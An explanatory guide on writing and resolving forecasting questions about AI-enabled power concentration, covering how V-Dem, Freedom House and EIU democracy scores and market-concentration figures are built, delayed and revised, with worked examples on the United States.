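# Using democracy indices and market concentration data to resolve forecasting questions about AI and the concentration of power

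## What a power-concentration question asks, and which measures it borrows

A forecasting question asks how likely a future outcome is, under a written rule that settles the answer later. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, people answer with probabilities and receive a score once the outcome is clear. Some of these questions ask whether artificial intelligence has helped a small group of people entrench itself in politics or the economy. No single event settles such a question the way a vote count settles an election, so its writers borrow measures that others publish for other purposes, such as scores of how democratic a country is, market shares, estimates of who owns AI computing capacity, and the weight of a few companies in a stock index.

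The written rule is called the resolution criteria, and to resolve a question is to apply them and declare yes, no, a number or a date. The criteria usually name a resolution source, the publication or dataset whose figure decides the answer. Careful writers add a fallback source in case the first one never appears. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept by taking part. If two careful readers reasonably interpret the criteria differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

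A question can also end without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because an expected data source has vanished. It resolves a question as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording does not cover them. Nobody receives a score in either case, so "annulment" can refer to both.

Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question that is too vague, and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The replacement is much clearer, but it is a different question, since a country can hold a poor score for decades without collapsing.

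### Why entrenchment has no date

Power concentration means a rise in the share of political, economic or coercive power that one actor or a small group holds. Entrenchment is power concentration that others can no longer effectively contest or reverse. Coups and mergers have dates, but entrenchment can happen in steps too small to count as events. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the risk by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that the line between democratic backsliding and an "executive coup", in which a sitting leader makes himself dictator, is "blurry and political".

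In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who wrote that introduction, described a more detailed scenario in which US democracy ends, but not on any particular day. The country still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates, increasingly using biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

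A second difficulty would remain even with a perfect record of events, because entrenchment is a claim about whether others could reverse a change if they tried. A well-informed observer in 1975 might have called Soviet rule irreversible, but it ended in 1991. On the resolution date, a resolver can observe at most that nobody has reversed the change yet.

Hadshar responds to the Soviet example by arguing that such regimes fell partly because they had rivals, and that a single AI-powered hegemon would have none. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting, and that a government of AI systems could preserve a leader's values after the leader's death. A resolver cannot check these arguments about mechanisms against a dataset. The same introduction also gives reasons power could stay distributed: AI capabilities may level off, competitors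 may catch up with the leader, and voters and regulators may push back while they still have the means.

### A definition in three parts

The most usable definition for a question writer comes from Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They have in mind a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power, of whatever kind, to severely disempower a majority of people, and in which the result becomes structurally entrenched as a self-reinforcing order "that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". They break this into three components:

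1. AI enables an actor to acquire power.
2. The actor uses that power to disempower a majority.
3. The disempowerment becomes entrenched.

Power here means an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. It can be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Published measures cover parts of this and fall into two groups.

Democracy scores are the first kind of measure. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes two indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) covers free elections and the freedoms they need, and its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates political rights and civil liberties in *Freedom in the World*, and the Economist Intelligence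 Unit (EIU) publishes a Democracy Index from 0 to 10. All three organizations score countries and rely largely on the judgement of experts or analysts. V-Dem also produces world figures. Drawing on them, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that the level of democracy the average person enjoyed in 2024 had fallen back to its 1985 level, and that autocracies outnumbered democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in twenty years. It also reported that since 2009 more people have lived in countries that are becoming more autocratic (now almost 40 per cent of humanity) than in countries that are democratizing (about 5 per cent). That trend is much older than the current generation of AI systems, so a question that requires only a falling score can easily resolve yes even if AI played no part in the decline.

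The second family of measures is economic concentration data. Stead and Hobbs cite three typical figures: Nvidia's chips accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These are shares of different things (sales, production and installed capacity), so none can substitute for another. Competition authorities often summarise the shares in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares. Looser measures include the weight of the largest companies in a stock index and the share of national income that goes to owners of capital.

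Broad economic shares need as much care as narrow ones. 80,000 Hours says that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, while a LessWrong essay also titled *Extreme power concentration* puts the United States at 26 per cent. The answer to a question with a 25 per cent threshold would depend on the source. For companies, 80,000 Hours divides Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by a world GDP of $110 trillion and gets about 0.6 per cent. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what the company pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value added at each stage.

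Set against the three components, the measures line up roughly like this:

| Component | Measures that bear on it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI enables an actor to acquire power | Market shares, compute ownership, stock-market weights | Whether the owner can turn chips or revenue into control over other people |
| The actor disempowers a majority | V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU scores; the capital share of income | Who gained the power that others lost; most military power |
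| The result becomes entrenched | None directly | A run of bad scores shows how long a condition has lasted, and not whether anyone could end it |

One cell in the last row is empty, but Stead and Hobbs do list mechanisms of entrenchment, and one or two have distant proxies. They expect people to lose leverage as automation makes their labour redundant, and a falling labour share of income would be consistent with that. They also expect leaders to need fewer allies once loyal AI systems can carry out orders that generals, officials or boards might refuse. No regularly published series tracks this second mechanism, which may well matter most.

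The fit in the second row is also looser than it appears. Hadshar's oligarchs would leave voting rights intact, so an expert filling in a questionnaire about elections might report little change. The opposite error is possible too. A dictator who seizes one country lowers its democracy score, but 80,000 Hours does not count that alone as AI-enabled power concentration, because no single government makes all the important decisions in the world. The LessWrong essay uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political, and notes that the four are surprisingly independent of each other. Democracy scores and market data cover political and economic power fairly well. They cover ideological power mainly through questions about free expression, and they barely cover military power.

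### When a proxy is good enough

The measures can still be used, and a question without a firm measure can be hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell food made from cultured animal products for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it. The paper distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from misalignment, in which a question's literal wording departs from its intent. A proxy is acceptable to the extent that it carries substantial information about what people care about. Media reports, for example, are a fine proxy for who won a presidential election. The LDI is a decent proxy for whether a government faces checks, but a poor one for whether a technology company could defy that government.

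One remedy is to replace a broad question with several narrow ones. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could say for certain whether its criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test, so the guidelines break it into questions about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place as a reserve currency, and public debt as a share of GDP. Questions about entrenchment fail for the same reason, and breaking them up also helps, but it has two limitations. First, *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments, points out that short-run, verifiable events are useful only if they really are precursors of the long-run outcome. Second, Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*,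 on an index that combines forecasts about specific threats, treats the choice of questions as a possible source of bias.

### Three claims that questions merge

The title of a typical question about AI and the concentration of power contains up to three claims: that power became more concentrated, that AI contributed, and that the change is lasting. Some of these can be true while others are false. If a junta takes over a country without using AI and falls after three years, only the first is true. If a chip company's market share rises because of demand for AI, then falls when rivals catch up, only the first two are true.

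A forecast on the merged question hides where people disagree, which makes it of little use to a policymaker. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that power becomes concentrated, a 30 per cent chance that AI contributes if it does, and a 50 per cent chance that the concentration is permanent if both happen. Multiplied together, these give 6 per cent. Another forecaster who gives 10, 75 and 80 per cent also gets 6 per cent. The first thinks power could well become concentrated, but probably without AI contributing. The second thinks concentration is unlikely, but that if it happened, AI would probably contribute and the concentration would probably last.

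A question's title can also claim more than its criteria test. One example is *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power*, which a user of the play-money betting site Manifold copied from the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The title attributes the change to AI. Under the criteria, the question's creator looks at pay gaps, the distribution of power and media coverage, and answers yes if the change is clearly large and discontinuous. The criteria don't test whether AI caused the change or whether it will last. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against headlines that make a stronger claim than the criteria. A human judge can notice things that no index records, such as Hadshar's oligarchs, but forecasters must then predict how the judge will decide as well as what will happen in the world. Metaculus does not let authors resolve their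 own public questions, though for a few important ones it appoints a panel called a Resolution Council.

Sometimes people want to know about the merged claim itself. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study in which AI experts picked it as one of the most informative questions about catastrophic risk. The criteria for such a question need an attribution clause, which requires AI to have caused or enabled the outcome, and a method for judging whether it did.

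Where no method exists, a conditional pair can keep the claims separate. In this Metaculus format, forecasters give the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not, and the platform later annuls the question whose condition was not met. A writer could ask how likely the LDI is to fall by a given amount if one company owns half of all AI computing capacity, and how likely it is to fall by that amount if no company does. The difference between the two probabilities measures how strongly forecasters associate the events. It does not show that one causes the other, because a third factor, such as a government that favours one company and also weakens the courts, could cause both.

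### A weak draft

Consider the question "Will AI lead to a less democratic United States by 2035?" It sounds reasonable, and most readers would feel able to put a number on it. Its writer has left at least these choices open:

- Which score stands for "democratic", and whether the question concerns that score or democracy itself. This has practical consequences: unless the criteria forbid it, Metaculus administrators will try to replace a source they judge defunct, obsolete or inadequate with an equivalent.
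- What the comparison point for "less" is, and which release of the data supplies it, given that publishers may revise past years.
- How large a fall counts. As the draft stands, a change in the third decimal place would do.
- Whether "by 2035" refers to the year a score describes or the year it comes out, and whether a dip followed by a full recovery counts.
- Whether "AI" includes facial recognition and the ranking algorithms of social networks, both of which were in use long before chatbots.
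- Whether "lead to" means that AI was the main cause, that the decline would not have happened without it, or merely that it played some part.
- Whether anyone has to gain. A score can fall amid disorder that strengthens nobody.
- Whether the decline has to last, and for how long after 2035.
- What happens if the source stops publishing, or if two indices point in opposite directions.

The phrase "lead to" also makes yes easier to support than no if the score falls. Some commentator will have blamed AI, while no institution publishes findings that AI played no part in a country's decline. The only realistic outcomes would then be yes and annulment, and Metaculus cautions against such questions. If the score holds steady, the answer is plainly no. A writer can fix the problem by having the question resolve no unless a named body attributes the decline to AI, but forecasters then have to estimate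 how likely that body is to investigate. Leaving the judgment to the resolver is hardly better, because Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, and nobody can establish the cause of a democratic decline that quickly.

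## How the democracy indices are scored, and how late the scores arrive

V-Dem's scores go through the most steps between an expert's opinion and a published number, and V-Dem documents those steps in detail. Many of the surprises in resolving a question come from these steps, so this section follows a V-Dem score from the beginning and then describes how Freedom House and the EIU differ.

### From five opinions to one estimate

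V-Dem sorts its questions into surveys by theme, such as elections, the judiciary, the legislature and the media. For each survey it recruits country experts, who usually rate a single country. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) gives the target as at least five experts for each country and survey. V-Dem usually recruits seven or more, because some never start or finish. For version 16 of the dataset, released in March 2026, it ended up with an average of 5.1. Most experts are academics. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, and V-Dem rejects people with close ties to a party or to senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly because rating a repressive government can be dangerous.

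The average of 5.1 is barely above the target of five, and some countries fall short on some questions. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *V-Dem Codebook v15*, strongly advise against using estimates based on three or fewer ratings, because they found that a score can shift noticeably when experts leave, even if little has changed in the country. The dataset gives the number of ratings for every expert-coded variable, and that number is worth checking before writing a question about a small country.

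Most of the survey questions are ordinal, meaning the answers have an order but no fixed distance between them. One question covers election violence by people outside the government. A rating of 0 means widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, 2 means limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country, and 4 means none. Two experts who agree on every fact about an election can still disagree about whether to rate it 2 or 3. Experts also state how confident they are in each rating.

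V-Dem uses a statistical model, called a measurement model, to combine the five ratings into one estimate with an uncertainty range. A simple average would not separate the effect of strict experts from that of bad conditions. The model assumes that a country has a true level of election violence on a continuous scale, that each expert perceives this level with some error, and that each expert then converts the perception into a category using personal cut-offs. It estimates the true levels, the cut-offs and each expert's reliability together, using the pattern of agreement and disagreement across all countries. It corrects for strictness and gives less weight to experts whose ratings are erratic.

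This only works if the model can distinguish low ratings caused by a strict expert from those caused by a country's real problems, which requires experts whose ratings overlap. V-Dem has several hundred "bridge" experts who rate more than one country over many years. It also asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. If an expert rates a vignette lower than most others do, that is evidence about the expert's cut-offs, since everyone read the same description. The model can't detect an error that all the experts on a country share, because such an error produces no disagreement.

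V-Dem's model produces a probability distribution for each question, country and year. V-Dem publishes the median as its best estimate, along with a 68 per cent credible interval, which is narrower than the 95 per cent interval many readers will expect. Even if the model is right, the true value will fall outside the published interval about one time in three.

### From single questions to the EDI and the LDI

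V-Dem next combines related questions into components that run from 0 to 1. The EDI has five of them: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression (which includes access to alternative sources of information). The EDI is the midpoint between a weighted average of the five components and their product. In the weighted average, clean elections, association and expression count for a quarter each, and elected officials and suffrage for an eighth each.

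The average lets a country offset a low score on one component with high scores on others, while in the product a single low score pulls down the whole result. A country with 0.9 on every component has an average of 0.9 but a product of only 0.59, so its EDI is about 0.75. People who read the EDI like an exam mark will therefore tend to think a country is doing worse than its components suggest.

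For the LDI, V-Dem adds a liberal component, which is the plain average of three indices: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. With L for the liberal component, the codebook's formula is:

LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would receive an LDI of exactly 0.5.

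Suppose a country scores 0.8 on both the EDI and the liberal component, L. Raising 0.8 to the power 1.585 gives about 0.702. The three terms are then 0.176, 0.200 and 0.281, and the LDI is about 0.66, lower than either score. If the government then starts ignoring the courts and the legislature, so that L falls to 0.6, while elections and the media stay as free as they were, the LDI falls to about 0.54 and the EDI doesn't change.

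V-Dem applies these formulas to 900 random draws from the distribution of each component, not to the published medians, and takes the median of the results. This carries the uncertainty in the components through to the final index. A resolver who recomputes the LDI from published components may therefore get a slightly different figure, and should use the published index.

The expression component draws on nine indicators, including government censorship of the media, harassment of journalists, and whether print and broadcast media criticize the government. None of the nine is specifically about online platforms or AI systems. V-Dem runs a separate survey on the politics of the internet and social media, but its answers don't feed into the EDI or the LDI. If a government or a company used chatbots to steer public opinion, the main indices would reflect it only to the extent that experts considered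 it when answering more general questions.

### How Freedom House and the EIU arrive at their totals

Freedom House scores each country by adding up points, without a statistical model. Its analysts, who include staff and outside writers, give 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, ten on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. Expert advisers review the proposed scores in meetings, and Freedom House decides the final ones. Analysts start from the previous year's points and normally change them only if something happened during the year to justify it. This keeps the scores stable from year to year, but a gradual decline in rights or liberties without a clear event can go unrecorded for some time.

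The EIU uses sixty indicators in five categories, which Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* lists as electoral processes, governance, civil liberties, political participation and political culture. Most indicators are scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The EIU converts each category's results to a scale from 0 to 10 and averages the five categories to get the overall score. Its own analysts decide most of the indicator scores, and others are based on opinion surveys and turnout figures. The EIU discloses less than Freedom House about who does the scoring and who checks it.

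Neither organization publishes an uncertainty range, so it's useful to know how much a single judgement affects the score. At Freedom House, the smallest possible change in one answer moves the total by one point out of 100. At the EIU, an average category contains twelve indicators, so changing one from 1 to 0 lowers the overall score by about 0.17. Although the EIU reports scores to two decimal places, a decline of 0.2 can come from little more than one changed answer.

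### What an event in January 2027 has to wait for

All three organizations score each calendar year and publish the scores the following year. The coding lag, which is the time between an event and the publication of a score that reflects it, is therefore long for events early in a year.

V-Dem has the most predictable release schedule. Every annual release from version 10 in 2020 to version 16 in 2026 came out in March, and the 2018 and 2019 releases came out in April. But *V-Dem Organization and Management v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) specifies only "spring", so a question should allow for a later date. In 2025, Freedom House and the EIU both published in late February.

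Freedom House names its report after the year of publication, the EIU names its report after the year it covers, and V-Dem numbers its dataset. When the Congressional Research Service updated *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) in August 2026, the newest figures came from *Freedom in the World 2026* and the *Democracy Index 2025*, which both describe 2025. A question about "the 2027 score" can therefore refer to 2026 or 2027, depending on the source.

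| Source | Latest edition, covering 2025 | Recent publication dates | First edition that can reflect January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Version 16 | March 2024, March 2025, March 2026 | Version 18, around March 2028 |
| Freedom House | *Freedom in the World 2026* | February 2025, then 2026 | *Freedom in the World 2028*, probably early 2028 |
| EIU | *Democracy Index 2025* | February 2025, then 2026 | *Democracy Index 2027*, probably early 2028 |

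Suppose that in January 2027 a president orders officials to ignore court rulings. V-Dem will probably release version 17 two months later, and newspapers will report its scores as the latest assessment of the country, but those scores will describe 2026. The first scores that can reflect the order should arrive in version 18, around March 2028, about fourteen months after the order. A question that closes on 31 December 2027 and asks for "the most recent V-Dem score" would therefore resolve on the state of the country in 2026, before the order.

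### The United States in version 16

The United States has the largest decline in the newest data. In its release statement for version 16, V-Dem puts the country's LDI at 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025, with a 68 per cent interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025. The EDI fell from 0.84 to 0.74, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.79 for 2025. V-Dem re-estimates past years with every release, so both scores in a comparison have to come from the same version.

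The fall in the LDI is hard to dismiss as noise. Doubling the width of the interval, so that it covers very roughly 95 per cent, puts its upper end at about 0.67 or 0.68, still well below the 2024 score of 0.75, although that score is uncertain too. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop in the LDI, a base rate of about one in 700. The largest drop was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940. A country already in decline surely has a higher chance than one in 700, but a forecaster who gives 20 per cent to another drop of this size should have a specific reason.

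The LDI formula can also be used to estimate how much each component contributed to the decline. Solving it for L with the rounded figures gives a liberal component of about 0.89 in 2024 and 0.74 in 2025. The LDI would have fallen to about 0.66 if only the liberal component had dropped, and to about 0.65 if only the EDI had, so the two contributed about equally. The LDI covers more than courts and legislatures because the EDI includes freedom of expression. V-Dem reports that several of the largest drops were in that area, including government censorship of the media and academic and cultural freedom. Others were in oversight of the executive, such as whether the legislature investigates unlawful conduct.

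The election-related scores hardly moved because experts answer election-specific questions only in years with an election. For 2025, V-Dem carried over the ratings of the 2024 elections, and it warns in its statement that this limits how far the EDI can fall in a single year. The limit matters because the clean elections component is a quarter of the weighted average and also one of the five factors in the product. Any steps officials took in 2025 to prepare for an unfair vote would barely have affected that component.

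According to the codebook by Coppedge and colleagues, V-Dem sets the clean elections component to zero once it no longer counts a country as an electoral regime. A coup that ended elections would therefore show up in the score, even though the carry-over hides gradual damage between elections.

The other two indices recorded much smaller declines for the same year. According to Pew Research Center, the United States fell from 84 to 81 at Freedom House and from 7.85 to 7.65 at the EIU. As a share of each scale, the declines were 18 per cent for V-Dem's LDI, 3 per cent for Freedom House and 2 per cent for the EIU. A question on whether "democracy scores fell" therefore resolves yes on all three indices, but one that requires a fall of a tenth of the scale resolves yes only on the LDI.

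### 31 December or the whole year

V-Dem's documents appear to contradict each other about what a yearly score describes. The release statement says that the scores report the situation on 31 December, but the methodology by Coppedge and colleagues says that the yearly dataset contains day-weighted means, in which each value counts in proportion to the number of days it was in force. The two methods can give very different scores for a country that changes a lot within one year.

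The codebook explains most of the difference. Experts' ratings are dated 31 December by default, but experts can add other dates if something changed during the year. V-Dem's software then adds a 1 January entry for all variables except election-specific ones, so that the 31 December entry does not have to represent the whole year, and averages across days. If no expert enters a date within the year, the yearly mean should equal the 31 December value, and both descriptions are correct. If some experts do, the two values differ, and the yearly file contains the mean. This is an inference from the codebook's description of the processing, but it fits both statements and suggests that the release statement is shorthand for the default date.

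V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the country-date dataset keeps the separate values within a year, while the country-year dataset averages them. If a component is 0.8 until the end of June and 0.4 from 1 July, its yearly mean is about 0.60, although its value on 31 December is 0.4. A forecasting question should therefore name the file as well as the index, for example "the variable v2x_libdem in the Country-Year dataset". It should also specify V-Dem's own download, since V-Dem guarantees the figures only when they come from its website or from Demscore, a Swedish research data service.

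The averaging has two consequences that question writers could easily miss.

If every expert dates a crackdown to 15 December, the new situation counts for 17 days out of 365, or about 5 per cent of the yearly score. If the experts leave the default date in place, the crackdown can count for the whole year. A forecaster can't know which they will do. For a question about an event in the last months of a year, it's safer to use the following year's score, though this adds twelve months to the wait.

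V-Dem attaches election ratings to the date of the vote and carries them forward from there. The US midterms are on 3 November 2026, with 59 days of the year left. If V-Dem applies its rules as written, the new clean elections score will therefore make up only about 16 per cent of the 2026 mean, and the score from the 2024 elections will make up the rest. Version 17 should be the first release to include the midterms, but they will not have full weight until version 18, around March 2028.

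A measure taken in January 2027 could take more than three years to affect the scores fully. Suppose its only effect is to let officials intimidate voters. The next regular national elections in the United States are in November 2028, so version 19, published around March 2029, would be the first to reflect the intimidation, and only for the last eight weeks of 2028. The full effect would appear around March 2030.

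### Which index for which question

The LDI is the best of the main indices for a question about a leader who escapes the control of courts and legislature. It reacted strongly in the American case and comes with an uncertainty range. A question only about courts can use one of its components, V-Dem's index of judicial constraints on the executive. This prevents a change in the media from causing a yes resolution, but the narrower index averages fewer indicators, so one expert's departure can move it more.

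The EDI is a better fit for questions about whether a country still holds meaningful elections. It's a poor choice for questions about gradual interference with voting unless the period includes an election and, preferably, the full year after it. The clean elections component has the same delay, but changes in press freedom don't affect it.

Freedom House suits forecasting questions meant for a wide audience, few of whom will want to consult a codebook. It publishes the points for each item with a written explanation, so forecasters can argue about specific answers and a resolver can see why a total changed. The drawback is that ties are likely, because scores are in whole points and most years will bring only small changes. A forecasting question about the United States after 2025 has to say whether a repeat of 81 counts as a decline.

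The EIU's index is the least suitable for questions about the concentration of power. The United States scored 7.85 every year from 2021 to 2024, so for much of that time a forecaster would have done best by predicting no change. The index also counts political participation and political culture, which can move in a different direction from checks on a government. If a power grab led to record turnout and protests, the rise in participation could offset part of the loss in other parts of the score. The index is more useful for questions about a country's broad standing over five or ten years.

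None of the three indices is suitable for a question that has to resolve within about a year of the event. A writer who wants to know by the end of 2027 whether a government has stopped obeying its courts would do better to ask about a dated act, such as a failure to comply with a named ruling by a given deadline. The index score can then be the subject of a second question that resolves in mid-2028.

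## Fixing the dataset version when past scores are revised

A question that resolves in mid-2028 depends on a dataset that doesn't exist yet. Version 18 of V-Dem will include scores for 2027 and new estimates for every earlier year. Suppose a writer in 2026 notes that the United States scored 0.57 on the LDI for 2025, and asks whether the score will be lower for 2027. By the time the question resolves, V-Dem's figure for 2025 may have changed.

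### Why the past changes

V-Dem's web page *Download the data* (2026) warns that comparing absolute index values across versions can be misleading, for four reasons. Experts add ratings with every annual update, and they may revise old ratings if they find better information. Some experts leave and V-Dem recruits others. V-Dem also keeps adding countries and extending its time series.

All of this changes the input to the measurement model, which V-Dem reruns on the ratings from all countries and years. Because the model compares experts with one another, a country's score can in principle shift even if none of that country's ratings changed. V-Dem considers such shifts normal and expects scores to change with each release.

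Revisions often improve scores. If an expert learns in 2027 that a government secretly ignored court orders in 2025, the expert should lower the 2025 rating. A score can also shift because one expert leaves a group of five, which is less desirable, but both kinds of change look the same in the published index. V-Dem's coder-level file, which contains the individual ratings, can help a resolver tell them apart, though checking it takes time.

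### The year 2024 in two versions

*Democracy Report 2025* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2025) used version 15 and counted 45 countries as autocratizing in 2024, meaning that they were in continuous decline under V-Dem's rules. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used version 16 and counted 44 for 2025. The lists in the later report put the revised figure for 2024 at 47 or more, because all 44 countries had begun their decline by 2024 and three others (Gabon, Lebanon and Mongolia) left the list when their decline ended in 2024.

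Version 15 lists 45 countries as autocratizing in 2024 and version 16 lists 47, but 18 countries changed status between the two. The year was already over when version 15 came out. Version 16 adds ten countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and drops eight. It dates the end of the decline to 2023 or earlier for six of those eight, and the other two, Sierra Leone and Sudan, now fall just below the threshold.

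| Status for 2024 | Version 15 | Version 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries autocratizing | 45 | At least 47 |
| United States | Not autocratizing | Autocratizing, first year |
| Croatia | Not autocratizing | Autocratizing since 2013 |
| South Korea | Autocratizing | Decline ended in 2023 |
| Sierra Leone, Sudan | Autocratizing | Just below the threshold |
| Democracies in the world | 88 | Probably 86 |

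The question "Was the United States autocratizing in 2024?" resolves no under version 15 of V-Dem's dataset and yes under version 16. Revised scores explain only part of this difference. V-Dem's rules often identify the start or end of a decline only after data for later years are available, and V-Dem also made small adjustments to the rules in 2026.

The last row of the table is an inference, and it suggests that comparing two reports can even get the direction of a change wrong. The reports give 88 democracies for 2024 and 87 for 2025. Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*, an article by an advocacy group, presents this as a fall. But the same article names three countries that went from democracy to autocracy and three that went from autocracy to democracy, and Nord and colleagues (2026) say that a fourth country, Mauritius, became a democracy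 again in 2025. If only these seven countries changed status, version 16 has 86 democracies for 2024, and the number rose by one.

Democracy Without Borders also gives 42 as the previous edition's number of autocratizing countries, although the figure in that edition is 45. A resolver checking whether the number rose in 2025 can therefore find a rise of two in the article, a fall of one between the two reports, and a fall of at least three within version 16.

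Before choosing a threshold for an index score, a question writer can measure how much past scores have been revised. Version 16 puts the American LDI at 0.85 before Donald Trump's first term, 0.73 at the end of it and 0.75 for 2024. V-Dem keeps older versions online, so anyone can compare their scores for the same years. If the scores typically differ between versions by 0.02, the answer to a question about a fall of 0.02 will depend largely on revisions.

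### Corrections between annual releases

Some revisions fix mistakes. In version 11, V-Dem used the wrong method to turn dated entries for some variables into yearly values, most often taking the highest value of the year instead of the last, or the reverse. According to V-Dem's *Dataset Archive*, version 11.1 corrected this and changed the regime category of 24 observations (each covers one country in one year). A related variable, which marks uncertain classifications, changed for 25 observations.

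The LDI and the EDI are not on the list of affected indices, because V-Dem calculates most indices directly from the dated entries. But every value changed in four accountability indices. One of them measures horizontal accountability, which is how far other state institutions can hold a government to account. A question writer could easily choose it for a question about a leader who escapes control.

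The version number doesn't capture every change. V-Dem replaced files for version 9 in May 2019 and again in June without changing the version number. The changes were minor. The first affected some tags and codebook entries, and the second affected two variables on GDP growth. A resolver should still save the file and note the download date.

The short documents that come with each download are also worth reading. One lists what is new, and another, V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes*, describes known problems, such as artificial jumps in some variables around 1900, where V-Dem joins two separately coded series. Such a jump could distort a base rate calculated from 1789 onwards. The codebook has an appendix on changes between versions.

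### Three version rules

One example is a question written in 2026 about whether the American LDI will fall by at least 0.05 between 2025 and 2027. In the table below, only the version 16 figure is real.

| Release | LDI for 2025 | LDI for 2027 | Change within the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 16, March 2026 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Version 18, around March 2028 | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Version 20, around March 2030 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −0.04 |

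Under a first-release rule, the resolver takes both scores from version 18, the first release that covers 2027. The score falls by 0.03, so the answer is no.

Under a latest-release rule, the resolver uses the newest version available on the resolution date. If that date is in mid-2030, both scores come from version 20. The score falls by 0.04, and the answer is again no.

Under a frozen-baseline rule, the resolver compares the 0.57 printed in the question with the 0.49 from version 18. The difference is a fall of 0.08, so the question resolves yes, even though no version of the dataset shows that fall. V-Dem's revision of the 2025 score accounts for 0.05 of it, which would meet the threshold even if the score had not declined after 2025. The rule can also get the direction of change wrong. If version 18 gave 0.54 for 2027, it would show an improvement of 0.02 since 2025, but the frozen baseline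 would still produce a fall of 0.03.

Question writers can easily freeze a baseline by accident. If a writer asks "Will the LDI for 2027 be below 0.57?" because 0.57 is the 2025 score, most forecasters will read it as a question about decline, even though it is worded as a question about a level. Revisions can also push a score across a round threshold such as 0.50, but a round number doesn't imply a comparison with 2025.

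The first-release rule is the best default because it produces an answer on a fairly predictable date, and later revisions can't change that answer. But it uses the least settled estimate of the final year, and forecasters have to predict the new baseline as well as the new score.

The latest-release rule makes more sense for judgements that benefit from hindsight. For example, experts will know more in 2032 than in 2028 about whether a decline that began in 2027 lasted. But if a resolver is a few weeks late in March, a new version may have changed the answer from yes to no, so the criteria should set a cut-off date for the release.

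### Changes of method

Freedom House and the EIU have no measurement model to rerun, so a frozen baseline is much safer with their scores. Freedom House's analysts start from the previous year's points, so the United States' 81 points for 2025 are a natural baseline for 2026.

The greater risk with these two indices is a change of method. If Freedom House redefined one of its 25 questions, or the EIU replaced one of its sixty indicators, a country's total could change even though nothing in the country had changed. The EIU also uses opinion surveys, and when a new survey replaces an old one, attitudes that shifted over several years can show up as a change in a single year.

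For Freedom House, the writer of a forecasting question can require the resolver to compare only the scoring questions that both editions share, since the points for each are public. For the EIU, it's probably simpler to annul the forecasting question if the publisher announces a change to the indicators or their weights.

V-Dem also changes its methods. It adopted its current rules for identifying autocratizing countries with the 2024 report, and Nord and colleagues (2026) caution that the numbers are not fully comparable with those in earlier reports. According to V-Dem's *Methodology v16*, the reference documents carry the same version number as the dataset, so naming the version in a question also settles which definitions apply.

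### The report is not the dataset

Many people will know V-Dem's findings from the annual Democracy Report. The 2025 edition was downloaded about 400,000 times, nearly as many as the dataset had been since 2016. But both editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent an official position of the V-Dem project, its Steering Committee or the V-Dem Institute. The Steering Committee endorses only the main democracy indices, not the regime categories that both reports use heavily.

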